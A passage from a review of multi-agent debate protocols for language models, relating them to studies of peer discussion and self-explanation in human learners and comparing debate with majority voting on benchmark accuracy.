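Under the theorem, as the number of answers pointing to one concept grows without bound, that concept alone determines the agent's next answer, and the question loses its influence. Estornell and Liu also prove that average accuracy after debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Both results rest on the strong assumption that the question and the other answers affect an agent only through the concept it settles on. The first result also concerns ever larger numbers of similar answers, whereas most debates have three to six agents. To check the tendency in practice, Estornell and Liu had models read eleven answers and varied how many of them gave one randomly chosen response. The models repeated that response more often as the number of copies increased.

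They propose three changes to the answers between rounds. Diversity pruning keeps only the answers that differ most from one another. Quality pruning keeps the answers most relevant to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in an answer, refutes them and writes a corrected version with as few changes as possible. Since nobody can observe the concepts directly, the two pruning steps compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another theorem states that if at least half the agents share a misconception, diversity pruning makes the debate less likely to end in it. When the majority is right, diversity pruning discards good answers, which is one reason to combine it with quality pruning.

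With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, using all the changes together raised accuracy on MMLU from 74 per cent for ordinary debate to 79, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 63 to 69. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 33 to 48 per cent with six copies of Llama 3, but fell from 19 to 18 with copies of Mistral. These gains are hard to credit to diversity alone. Refutation gives every answer an extra round of correction, which could help a single agent too, and Estornell and Liu report that some of the changes did harm when used separately. Embeddings are also poor at distinguishing lines of arithmetic, so pruning explains the large arithmetic gains less well than the others.

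Filtering can only choose among the answers that the agents happen to produce. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) moves the choice to the start, selecting a varied set of first answers from a larger pool before the debate begins and having agents state their confidence. Liu and colleagues go a step further back and change how each agent produces its answer. This is the nearest counterpart to seating two children of equal ability on opposite sides of the village. All the agents run on the same model, but each has to use a different method:

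- Chain of thought works through the problem step by step.
- Step-back prompting first identifies the general principle and then applies it.
- Program of thoughts writes a short Python program and runs it.

To find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13, an agent using step-back prompting might check that 25 + 144 = 169, which shows that the triangle has a right angle, and then take half of 5 × 12 to get 30. An agent writing a program might use a formula that needs only the three sides. An error in one method is unlikely to reappear in the other. The agents then exchange solutions as in the 2023 protocol, each keeping its own method, and the most common answer is taken as final.

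Mixing reasoning methods brings only small gains over ordinary debate. On 700 competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.1 per cent with mixed methods and 70.6 when all three agents used chain of thought, a difference of four problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 41.9 and 40.4. With Llama 3, three agents that all wrote programs scored 46.4 per cent on the competition problems, while the mixed group scored 45.7. Liu and colleagues explain that programs suit calculation and that Llama 3 handles varied methods less well. A weak method can therefore lower accuracy even though it adds variety, so the designer has to know in advance which methods are good enough to include.

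### Agents that choose how to respond

All these protocols fix how an agent must respond to a disagreement before anyone knows what the disagreement is about. Gu and colleagues argue that this causes failures. Agents that always borrow from each other can swap answers endlessly, while agents that always defend their own answers get stuck when every answer is wrong.

One debate system has two debaters and a neutral observer. Each debater gives an answer and a numbered list of reasons. The observer compares the lists item by item, marks which reasons match and which differ, reports whether the answers agree, and decides whether to end the debate. If the debate continues, each debater chooses whether to adapt its own answer using the other's reasons, revise it independently, or keep it. It also chooses whether to comment on the other's answer. After making both choices, it writes its next answer.

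In one example, the debaters have to pick the funniest alteration of the film title "Rain Man" from "ruin man", "rains man", "rain men" and "rainmman". The first debater starts with "rains man" and the second with "rain men", both wrong. In round two, the first switches to "ruin man". The second, writing at the same time, switches to "rains man", which the first has just abandoned. In round three, the first keeps its answer and the second adopts it. If the protocol had made both debaters adapt in every round, they could have swapped answers instead of agreeing.

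On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 with this system averaged 61.0 per cent. The protocol of Du and colleagues averaged 50.2, that of Liang and colleagues 52.1, and the best competing system 52.5. When the experimenters replaced the debaters' choices with random ones, accuracy on questions about dates fell from 71.0 to 47.0 per cent, which suggests that debaters need to choose responses that fit the situation as well as have a range to choose from. Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to the theory of conflict regulation.

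The size of the gain should be treated with some caution because the main table compares debate systems only with one another, not with a single agent or a vote. The biggest improvement, from 36.2 to 65.9 per cent, came on multi-step arithmetic, where writing out numbered reasons may help even without a partner. Gu and colleagues also did not report how often the debaters chose each response, which would have shown whether they re-examined the problem or mostly borrowed from their partners.

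### Opponents for human learners

The most literal applications of sociocognitive conflict have a model disagree with a person. Kim and colleagues designed an agent that joins two human players in a spoken game about dilemmas in AI ethics, such as whether to allow the development of killer robots. Each player first agrees or disagrees with a proposal and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The agent then takes the opposite side if both players chose the same one, or joins the less confident player if they chose different sides.

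The agent can change its position during the game. Its initial strength of opinion is the average of the players' confidence, and the program adjusts this when it detects a persuasive argument. As the game proceeds, the program drafts several remarks, some conversational and some meant to deepen the discussion. It scores each for relevance, likely impact and fit with the stage of the game, and voices one only if the score is high enough or the conversation would otherwise stall.

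The evidence so far is a pilot in which four participants used a simpler, single-player version, so the rule for joining the less confident side was not tested. The participants rated the agent's competence at 4.0 on a seven-point scale and its similarity to themselves at 3.4, and one complained that its sudden change of opinion disrupted the conversation. Kim and colleagues measured how people perceived the agent, but not whether they understood the dilemmas better afterwards.

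Tanprasert and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which 144 undergraduates prepared arguments for a debate with the help of an artificial peer. Each student worked with two versions of the peer, both of which had a preset conflict with the student and a common goal. One version received only this general idea, while continuous moderation held the other to the rules of Constructive Controversy. These rules include setting out the differences between two positions before combining them, and changing one's mind when the evidence is good. Half the students knew how the agents were designed.

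The experimenters measured the length of the conversations, the time taken, the quality of the final arguments, and the students' reported engagement, control and ownership. Students who cared most about efficiency and control liked the unmoderated agent because it stopped pushing back when they asked it to. Students who wanted an intellectual challenge preferred the moderated one and said it stimulated their creativity. Knowing about the design lowered students' opinion of the agents' abilities. Unlike the Geneva studies, the experiment did not include a delayed test that students took alone, so these measures describe only the collaboration.

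Some of the rules could work in a group made only of models. The easiest to transfer is conditional opposition, in which one agent takes the other side only when all the first answers agree. Liang and colleagues assign an opponent to every question, even when the debaters would have disagreed anyway. Unlike a dilemma about killer robots, a sum does not have two defensible sides, so if the agents are unanimous because they are right, the opponent must argue for something false. The Geneva children gained nothing from an adult whose arrangement of the village made no sense. An opponent for models would therefore also need the second half of Kim and colleagues' design, the ability to give up its position when the other side has the better argument.

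Joining the less confident side is harder to transfer to language models. Du and colleagues found that agents asked about their confidence reported high confidence in everything, so a designer would have to estimate confidence another way, such as from how often an agent gives the same answer when asked again.

Continuous moderation may matter even more for models than for students. The unmoderated agent's instructions included a conflict, but the agent dropped it when asked, which suggests that an opening instruction to disagree can lose its effect as a conversation goes on. A program could check each turn and remind an agent that has stopped giving reasons or that keeps raising an objection after it has been answered. The observer used by Gu and colleagues already does part of this by listing where two explanations differ before either agent revises its answer.

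## How do protocols make models explain their answers and consider what others believe?

In most debate protocols, agents exchange reasons along with their answers. Some designers also specify who explains to whom, what kind of remark each message must be, or what an agent must write down about its own beliefs. Studies of human learners give some support for this, but in those studies the person who explains tends to gain more than the person who receives the explanation.

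### Giving and receiving explanations

In 1989, the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked eight college students to talk through worked examples from a physics textbook. The more successful half later scored 82 per cent on the problems, and the other half 46 per cent. The more successful students had given an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the others. This doesn't show that explaining helped them, because good students may just explain more.

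Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, prompted students to explain a text as they read it. Fourteen eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage about blood circulation and explained each sentence aloud, while ten others read the passage twice. One student, after reading that the septum divides the heart into two sides, added that it was like a wall that stops the blood from getting mixed up, which the passage had left readers to infer. The students who explained gained 32 percentage points from pre-test to post-test, and the others gained 22. On the hardest questions, which required knowledge that the passage did not state, the two groups gained 22.6 and 12.5 points respectively.

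The second reading was supposed to equalise study time, but the students who explained still spent about two hours on the passage on average, and the others about one. The experimenters also asked the first group at 22 places what a part of the circulatory system was for, which pointed those students to what was worth explaining. Later evidence makes extra time a less likely explanation. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, a statistical summary of many experiments, found small to moderate immediate gains whether or not the experimenters had controlled study time. It found much less evidence that the gains last or appear in ordinary classrooms.

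Noreen Webb, who studies learning in small groups, argues that fitting an explanation to another student's difficulty can push the helper to work out a fuller one. According to Chi and colleagues, her 1989 review of 19 studies found that students who gave elaborate explanations achieved more, while receiving them had few significant benefits. These are correlations, so the students may have explained more because they already understood the material. Having an audience may also matter less than Webb suggests. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks down the results of one meta-analysis by type of prompt. Asking learners to justify something raised their scores by 0.42 standard deviations across 20 studies, and asking them to justify it for someone else raised them by 0.43 across eight.

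Webb found little benefit in receiving explanations, which is awkward for designers of debate protocols because debate mainly adds the chance to receive them. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is already doing something like self-explanation, and most agents do this before the debate begins.

### Groups in which nobody was right

Evidence from lecture halls is more encouraging. In a genetics course at the University of Colorado, Michelle Smith and her colleagues had 350 students answer questions with clickers, discuss them with their neighbours, and answer again. The students then worked alone on a second question about the same concept but with a different story. As in the Geneva experiments, this last step tested whether students who switched to the right answer had understood it.

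The blog post *peer instruction works* (2012) reports that about half the students were right at first, just under 70 per cent were right after discussion, and over 70 per cent got the new question right. Scheffer, in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*, adds that 77 per cent of those who went from wrong to right during discussion also got the new question right, as did 44 per cent of those who had been wrong both times. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Some groups reached the right answer although none of their members had it at first, so copying from a neighbour can't explain every success. However, every student discussed the question, so the results don't show how many would have improved by thinking alone for a few more minutes.

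Students may also switch because a neighbour sounds sure. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, tested this with 208 students in six psychology classes. The students answered 86 questions between them, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, discussed each question with a partner and answered again. Accuracy rose from 65 to 72 per cent. If each pair had adopted the more confident partner's answer, accuracy would have reached 69 per cent.

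When partners disagreed, students with a wrong answer switched to the right one 42 per cent of the time, while students with the right answer gave it up 21 per cent of the time. After adjusting for both partners' confidence, Tullis and Goldstone found that the odds of keeping an answer were about 4.5 times higher if it was correct. They conclude that discussion reveals how coherent an answer is. Students may also have conveyed certainty in ways that a ten-point confidence rating does not capture, since most of the classes did not require them to tell their partner their rating.

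Accuracy would have been 80 per cent if the pairs had chosen the correct answer whenever one partner had it, so discussion produced only about half of the possible gain. Partners who agreed changed their answers less than 3 per cent of the time, so pairs who shared a wrong answer nearly always kept it, like the Geneva beginners who made the same mistake as each other.

*How Effective Is Peer Interaction in Facilitating Learning?* (Tenenbaum, Winstone and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of 7,103 participants aged 4 to 18 and found that working with peers had a moderate average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations over other ways of learning. Working with a peer was no more effective than working with an adult. *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), a follow-up to the genetics study, found that discussion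 followed by the instructor's explanation worked better than either did alone.

### Explanations, confidence and a weighted vote

An early protocol that treated explanation as persuasion came from Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*. Its three agents were different models, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, which met in a kind of round-table conference:

1. Each agent answers alone, explains its reasoning step by step, and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
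2. The program groups identical answers and shows every agent all the explanations and confidence levels. It also adds a few "convincing samples".
3. All the agents write a new answer, explanation and confidence level at the same time.
4. The discussion ends when they agree, or after three rounds. A weighted vote decides the group's answer.

The convincing samples for each agent are four questions that it answered wrongly alone but correctly after reading a human explanation, together with those explanations. The other agents see these samples, so before ChatGPT writes to Bard, it has read four explanations that corrected Bard's answers.

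In the vote, the group's answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $p_i$ is its stated confidence, and $f$ converts that confidence into a weight. The program adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the largest total. If two hesitant agents with weights of 0.3 answer "yes" and a confident one with a weight of 0.8 answers "no", the group's answer is "no". The conversion matters because language models tend to state high confidence in nearly everything, as Du and colleagues also found.

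Chen and colleagues tested the protocol on seven sets of questions, mostly using 100 questions from each. On questions about dates, it scored 86.7 per cent, compared with 75.3 for a debate among three copies of Claude 2. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, it scored 79.0, compared with 71.3 for the Claude 2 debate and 75.6 for GPT-4 alone. They also tested the protocol with parts removed one at a time.

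| Version of ReConcile | Accuracy on StrategyQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Weighted vote on the first answers, before discussion | 74.3 |
| Full protocol, after two rounds | 79.0 |
| No confidence levels, and an ordinary majority vote | 77.7 |
| Identical answers not grouped | 76.7 |
| No convincing samples | 74.5 |
| Three copies of ChatGPT in place of three models | 72.2 |

Discussion raised accuracy by 4.7 points over a vote on the agents' first answers. Without the convincing samples, the final score was almost the same as that vote. The agents write their first answers without seeing any samples, so exchanging explanations and confidence levels seems to have added almost nothing by itself on this test. This conclusion is tentative because the test had 100 questions and scores varied by one or two points between runs.

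On the date questions, however, the agents discussed without convincing samples, because that set had no human explanations to draw on. They still scored eight points above Claude 2, the best of the three models alone. It is unclear how much of that lead came from discussion, because a vote among three different models can also beat the best of them.

Sharing confidence made only a small difference here. It mattered more in *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), a protocol in which agents skip the debate when the first answer looks reliable. Hiding the confidence levels lowered a small Llama model's StrategyQA score by 3.06 points. The same model scored 70.74 per cent whether it debated every question or none, so the benefit came from choosing which questions to debate. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also varies whether agents see one another's confidence.

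### A tutor with no more knowledge than the student

Özdemir and Oztop (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction*, cite Vygotsky's idea that learners can do more with guidance than alone. Vygotsky's best-known examples pair a learner with a more capable partner, but here the tutor and student are copies of the same small coding model. Özdemir and Oztop rely instead on research into peer tutoring among equals, and on the observation that people often miss a mistake in their own code but notice it in someone else's.

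The student writes a program and may output only code. The tutor, which has no access to the right answers, replies with a list of strengths, a list of problems, instructions for improvement, and a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". If the verdict is "correct", the exchange stops. Otherwise the student revises the program, up to a fixed number of times.

One problem in the test set describes a factory that starts with some number of parts in storage. Each day it makes as many new parts as the remainder when the stock is divided by $m$, and the program must report whether production ever stops. If the student's program just simulates each day, it never finishes when the factory starts with 1 part and $m = 5$, because the remainders cycle through 1, 2, 4 and 3. A tutor that notices the cycle can tell the student to stop after $m$ days and print "No". The tutor's instructions list infinite loops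 among the things to look for.

With tutoring, the student's final programs passed an average of 31.62 per cent of the test cases on 100 programming problems, compared with 28.97 per cent for debate and 29.45 per cent for a single round of self-review. The margins of error overlap, so tutoring's clearer advantage is that it used less than a quarter as much text as debate.

Very little of the lead in accuracy came from tutoring. Özdemir and Oztop report that the tutor's feedback improved the student's first programs by 0.83 points. The first programs must therefore have scored about 30.8, already higher than the final score for debate. The effect may be small because only the tutor explains anything in this protocol, although the student is the one that has to improve. The researchers did not test a tutor that gives only its verdict, so even the 0.83 points may come from the student having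 another try.

### Messages with a declared purpose

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) requires agents to declare which of 14 "typed epistemic acts" each message performs, such as challenging a claim, grounding it in evidence or updating their own position. In ordinary debate, a single message can mix agreement, objection and repetition. Agents must also state each message's purpose and the earlier contribution it addresses. The program rejects any message that breaks the format and requests another. When one agent challenges a claim, the other is expected to defend, refine or update it, or concede.

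The agents have four roles: the Framer defines the problem, the Explorer suggests options, the Challenger looks for weaknesses and the Integrator combines ideas. They first write proposals privately, and the program merges these into at most five options. The agents then challenge and revise the options and score up to three finalists. The session ends if one finalist is clearly ahead or no serious objection remains. If neither happens within two rounds, fallback rules force a decision, as they did in about half of the sessions. The output also records any minority view and the conditions for reopening the question.

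Prakash tested the system on 45 open-ended tasks in areas such as software design and public policy, and had another language model rate the results from 1 to 10. The system averaged 8.24 and free-form debate averaged 7.75, a difference that could be due to chance. Without five routine tasks, the system's lead grew to 0.95 points and was statistically reliable. But a single agent scored 8.84 with about 1/62 as much text. On the routine tasks, the system scored 5.39 and free-form debate scored 8.58, because the system's agents invented disagreements about problems with clear answers.

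The typed acts had no measurable benefit. When Prakash let the agents write freely within the same stages, the average score was 8.32. That figure comes from only 25 of the tasks, and the scores varied widely, so the acts could still have a modest effect in either direction. The system did best on five "hidden profile" tasks, which require combining partial information from different perspectives. It scored 9.56 on these, but a single agent that received the whole problem scored 9.25. Labels may also fail to change what an agent does. Prakash warns that even an agent with the role of Challenger can soften its objections over several rounds.

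A simpler version of the idea has done better on questions with definite answers. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent supports, rebuts, refines or questions a particular peer's current reasoning, and the peer then decides how to revise its answer. On competition mathematics, graduate-level science and questions about common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the majority answer by an average of 3.52 percentage points over standard debate. Adding it to Liu and colleagues' mixed-method debate produced a 4.06-point gain. Agents also made more revisions that corrected mistakes.

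Of these protocols, this one comes closest to Webb's idea of fitting an explanation to someone's difficulty. In standard debate, an agent that gets the fence problem wrong reads another full solution and has to find the difference itself. Here, a peer can point to the division and explain that it counts the gaps. The targeted remarks also give the agents more to write and read, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation.

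### Written records of belief

Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, give each agent a written list of its beliefs, which they call a belief box. Each belief has a strength from 1 to 5, and the agent also receives an open-mindedness level from 1 to 5. After each round, the agent rereads the debate and rates its beliefs again. The intended rule for one belief is

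$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

where $v$ is the old strength, $a$ is the force of the argument, and $\lambda$ is the agent's open-mindedness on a scale from 0 to 1. If a belief has strength 5 and an argument pushes it down by 2, an agent with $\lambda = 0.5$ ends up at 4. The program does not do this arithmetic. The model reads the debate and estimates the result.

Two agents debated 46 cases about professional ethics, such as whether an ordinary insurance sale was misconduct. Agents told to be more open-minded changed their beliefs more often. An agent was also more persuasive when its belief box contained the position it was defending. But open-mindedness made agents more willing to abandon the better-supported side as well as the worse one. An instruction that raises both kinds of change equally doesn't make a group more accurate. In the classes that Tullis and Goldstone studied, discussion helped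 because students were twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

A further test used 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One agent started with the correct answer and the highest level of open-mindedness, and the others defended a wrong one. With a single opponent, Llama 3.3 gave up the correct answer in 18.4 per cent of debates, and GPT-4o-mini in 3.2 per cent. With three opponents, these rates fell to 15.0 and 0.6 per cent. On the ethics cases, Phi-4 changed its belief more often against four opponents than against one, while Llama 3.3 changed its belief less often. The experiment did not measure whether belief boxes improve a group's answers.

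### Modelling a particular partner

A belief box records an agent's own beliefs. Considering a partner's beliefs is a different task, closer to the one studied in research on how children work out what someone else knows. An agent would have to estimate what its partner thinks and why, and choose its reply accordingly.

ReConcile's convincing samples show an agent what has changed a partner's answer before, though not what the partner currently believes. Chen and colleagues found that removing only the samples lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The samples are also solved questions of the same kind as the test, so they might help an agent regardless of whom it is addressing. However, eight worked examples alone raised Claude 2's score on StrategyQA only from 73.7 to 74.3.

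Chen and colleagues also tried showing each agent the samples that had convinced it, along with those that had convinced the others, and accuracy stayed about the same. A more informative test would swap the samples, so that an agent addressing Bard reads explanations that had convinced Claude 2. If accuracy stayed at 79 per cent, the gain would not come from knowledge of the particular partner.

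A protocol could also have the agent write down what it thinks its partner believes before replying. This guess is easy to check against the partner's own explanation. To test whether making this guess helps, an experimenter could have other agents write an equally long note about the problem instead, since any improvement might otherwise come from the extra writing.

### Answers with and without reasons

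If discussion is useful because of the explanations, agents that read one another's reasons should improve more than agents that see only the answers. The usual experiments cannot show this because they don't test explanations separately from answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), for example, compares a vote on agents' first answers with a vote after they have exchanged full solutions. Debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, but the agents saw both the others' answers and their reasons, so either could have misled them. The StrategyQA tests of ReConcile also lack an answers-only comparison, since every version of the discussion kept the explanations.

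The missing experiment would start from one set of first answers and vary only what each agent reads before it answers again.

| What the agent reads | What an agent that answered 10 to the fence problem would see | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | A request to check its work | The benefit of a second look |
| Answers only | "11" | The added effect of knowing that another agent disagrees |
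| Answers with reasons | "11, because the first post comes before any gap" | The added effect of a relevant explanation |
| Answers with irrelevant text of the same length | "11", followed by correct remarks about fences | Whether any longer message is equally persuasive |

The experimenter would need to count changes from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones. A good explanation of a wrong answer can mislead an agent that was right, so seeing reasons might make agents change their answers more often without making them more accurate. The theory predicts that agents in the third condition will correct more mistakes than those in the second and fourth, without abandoning correct answers at a correspondingly higher rate.

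## Does discussion beat a vote among independent answers?

Discussion can improve a group's answer because agents correct one another's mistakes, but it can also look useful merely because the group has several answers to choose from. A majority vote also draws on several answers, so comparing the two methods shows whether the discussion itself helps. When both use the same amount of computing, discussion usually ties with the vote or loses to it. Discussion has won in a few settings, mostly when the agents were chosen to be right on different questions or when rules limited when and how they argued.

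### The arithmetic of voting

If three agents independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Five such agents reach 68.3 per cent and nine reach 73.3. Accuracy rises because the agents' mistakes are independent, so the others tend to outvote whoever is wrong. When each agent is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single agent. Three agents who are each right with probability 0.4 produce a correct majority only 35.2 per cent of the time.

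With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the support. If an agent gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2, a vote among three agents, with ties broken at random, is right 44.8 per cent of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove more generally that as long as the right answer is the single most probable one, the vote becomes almost certain to find it as the number of agents grows.

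Real agents are less independent than this suggests, because some questions are hard for every copy of a model. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy and half are hard, and a model is right on 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones, or 60 per cent overall. A vote among three copies is right on 97.2 per cent of the easy questions and 21.6 per cent of the hard ones. The average is 59.4 per cent, slightly worse than a single copy, and adding voters would make the group wrong even more often on the hard questions. Discussion could help with these, because on 44.1 per cent of them exactly one of the three copies is right and could in principle persuade the others.

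Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, use the term "recoverable headroom" for the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote misses it. They divide the gain from discussion into three parts:

$$G = H R + N I - V L$$

$H$ is the recoverable headroom and $R$ is the fraction of it that discussion recovers. $N$ is the share of questions that no agent got right at first, and $I$ is the fraction of those that the group solves anyway. $V$ is the share that the vote already had right, and $L$ is the fraction of those that discussion turns wrong. With three independent agents that are each right with probability 0.6, $H$ is 28.8 per cent, $N$ is 6.4 per cent and $V$ is 64.8 per cent. A discussion that recovers a third of the headroom and solves nothing new gains 9.6 points over the vote. If it also turns about 15 per cent of the correct majorities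 wrong, it loses that whole gain, so a group can correct many mistakes and still do no better than the vote.

The comparison also has to hold compute equal. Three agents who discuss for three rounds write nine answers, so they should be compared with a vote among nine independent answers. At 0.6 accuracy per answer, a discussion that reached 70 per cent would beat a vote of three but lose to a vote of nine. Matching the number of answers still favours discussion, because it ignores the compute each agent uses to read what the others wrote.

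### The first sceptical comparisons

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested the main debate protocols on GPT-3.5 with many settings and seven sets of questions. On 1,273 questions from American medical licensing exams, the best version of Du and colleagues' protocol scored 64 per cent, and the best version of Liang and colleagues' scored 58. A single agent scored 60, as did self-consistency, which takes a vote among several answers from the same model. The highest score, 65, came from Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples, shuffles the answer options and takes a vote without any discussion.

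Debate did no better on questions chosen to require more reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best single agent scored 33 per cent and the best version of Du and colleagues' protocol scored 27 per cent. Debate had isolated successes. For example, Liang and colleagues' protocol narrowly came first at tracking chess positions. But comparing best scores favours methods with many settings to try, so Smit and colleagues also compared the methods using settings chosen on other datasets. In that comparison, voting and Medprompt led on the medical questions. On the other questions, only voting and Liang and colleagues' protocol beat a single agent.

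When Smit and colleagues tested Liang and colleagues' debate method, which assigns an opponent, the final answers were on average less accurate than the first agent's opening answer. Adjusting how much the agents were told to agree improved the results enough to beat every method without debate in the study. Debate was therefore at least harder to tune than a vote.

In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a better prompt could replace discussion. They tested ChatGPT on 100 commonsense questions, 100 school word problems and 460 logic problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt. They also built a protocol in which six agents work in small groups. Each agent sees the explanations from its own group but only the answers from the other groups.

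| Method | Average accuracy without a worked example (%) | With a worked example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Du and colleagues' protocol, three agents | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Liang and colleagues' protocol, three agents | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' group discussion, six agents | 70.8 | 74.5 |

Without an example in the prompt, two of the protocols beat the single agent. With one, the single agent had the best average, though the group protocol kept a small lead on the logic problems, 77.4 per cent against 76.1, a difference of six problems. Statements in the logic problems can be true, false or unknown, and agents often confused "false" with "unknown" until the prompt explained the difference. Discussion may have been compensating for unclear instructions, while using several times as much computation as a single agent with clearer ones. Wang and colleagues also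 looked at questions that a single agent answered correctly and a group got wrong. Most often an agent gave up a correct answer after reading a wrong one, sometimes when most of the group had started out right.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks and again found no consistent advantage over simpler methods, even when debate was given more computation.

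Choi and colleagues used a vote as the main baseline for judging discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, either voting immediately or first holding one of several kinds of discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 76.9 per cent for the vote, 73.8 for the best discussion and 72.1 for a single agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4, 69.9 and 62.0.

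For Qwen, nearly all of the vote's lead comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the discussion format that did best overall scored 76. Over the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2 per cent and that format 73.4. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Discussion therefore sometimes did much worse than the vote, and elsewhere it often used more computation for about the same result.

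Choi and colleagues also found a reason to distrust some earlier results that favoured debate. They first scored answers to school word problems with the extraction program from the 2023 debate experiments, and debate beat the vote by 75.3 per cent to 67.0. After they had every agent mark its final answer in a fixed format, the vote led by 94.0 per cent to 88.7. The program had missed more correct answers in the vote than in the debate.

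### Why counting answers gains nothing

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model an agent as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and its "belief" is the right answer's share. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself, regardless of the reasons given.

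The model needs one more assumption, which is that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when all the agents start out identical and everyone reads everyone. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Let the agent's belief be $p$ and its total weight $A$. The weight on the right answer is $pA$.
2. The agent reads $n$ answers. The agents that wrote them have an average belief of $p$, so it can expect $np$ of the answers to be right.
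3. After the update, the expected weight on the right answer is $pA + np$, and the total weight is $A + n$.
4. The expected new belief is $(pA + np)/(A + n)$, which equals $p$.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where playing longer does not raise the expected total. Similarly, a particular discussion may end in the right or wrong answer, but the average over many discussions stays where it began.

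Suppose three agents have beliefs of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and each has a total weight of 3. Each reads three answers, so what it reads counts as much as what it already believed, and on average it moves halfway towards the group mean of 0.6. The expected beliefs become 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75. The weakest agent improves by as much as the strongest gets worse, so the mean stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected group mean stays the same, even when the agents' beliefs differ, if all agents have the same total weight and read everyone.

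Under this model, a vote after discussion can be less accurate than a vote before it. For example, if three identical agents each place a weight of 3 out of 5 on the right answer, and only one wrong answer is available, a vote on their first answers is right 64.8 per cent of the time. After one exchange, all three agents have been influenced by the same three answers, so their errors cancel less well and the vote is right 64.2 per cent of the time.

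The theorem's result depends mostly on the counting assumption, because an agent that gives a bad argument as much weight as a good one can't learn anything from arguments. The theorem proves that discussion needs some asymmetry in favour of the truth, such as right answers being easier to defend, not that discussion is useless. The students in Tullis and Goldstone's classes had that asymmetry, while Estornell and Liu's theorem about shared misconceptions describes one that favours error.

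Choi and colleagues tested the prediction that debate leaves agents' expected accuracy unchanged by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents from the first debate round to the fifth. Accuracy barely changed on medical and commonsense questions, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. In arithmetic, single copies of Qwen got 81.4 per cent of the problems right, compared with 54.0 per cent for the agents in the first debate round. Drops this large should not occur if the prediction holds, so discussion seems to have done harm in these cases.

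They also tested rules that made the way agents change their answers asymmetric. In one version, agents that reached the right answer always kept it, which requires an answer key. With Qwen after five rounds, this raised average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent, well above the 76.9 per cent achieved by a vote without discussion. In another version, which needs no key, each agent adopted the majority's previous answer 30 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 76.3 per cent after two rounds, just below the vote.

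### Designs that break the symmetry

One reply to the martingale argument is to build protocols that violate its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* does this in two ways. It starts from varied first answers, which makes the right one more likely to be present, although the later rounds still do not favour it on average. It also trains agents to report their confidence accurately and to give more weight to confident peers, which lets beliefs drift towards the truth if more confident agents are more often right. Together, these changes beat both ordinary debate and the vote on six benchmarks. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term to the belief update for each agent's private critique of what it reads. If training makes that critique favour right answers, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

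Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, broke the symmetry without any training, by giving one agent the final word:

1. A leader answers alone. The program checks how probable the model considered each piece of that answer, and stops if the model was confident throughout.
2. If it was not, another agent challenges the answer, and the leader revises it.
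3. If the leader is still unsure, a supporting agent offers help and the leader revises again. An expert agent is available as a last resort.

Only the leader reads the others' messages, and it reads them one at a time. The researchers compared this scheme with a single answer, a vote among seven answers, and a debate among three agents.

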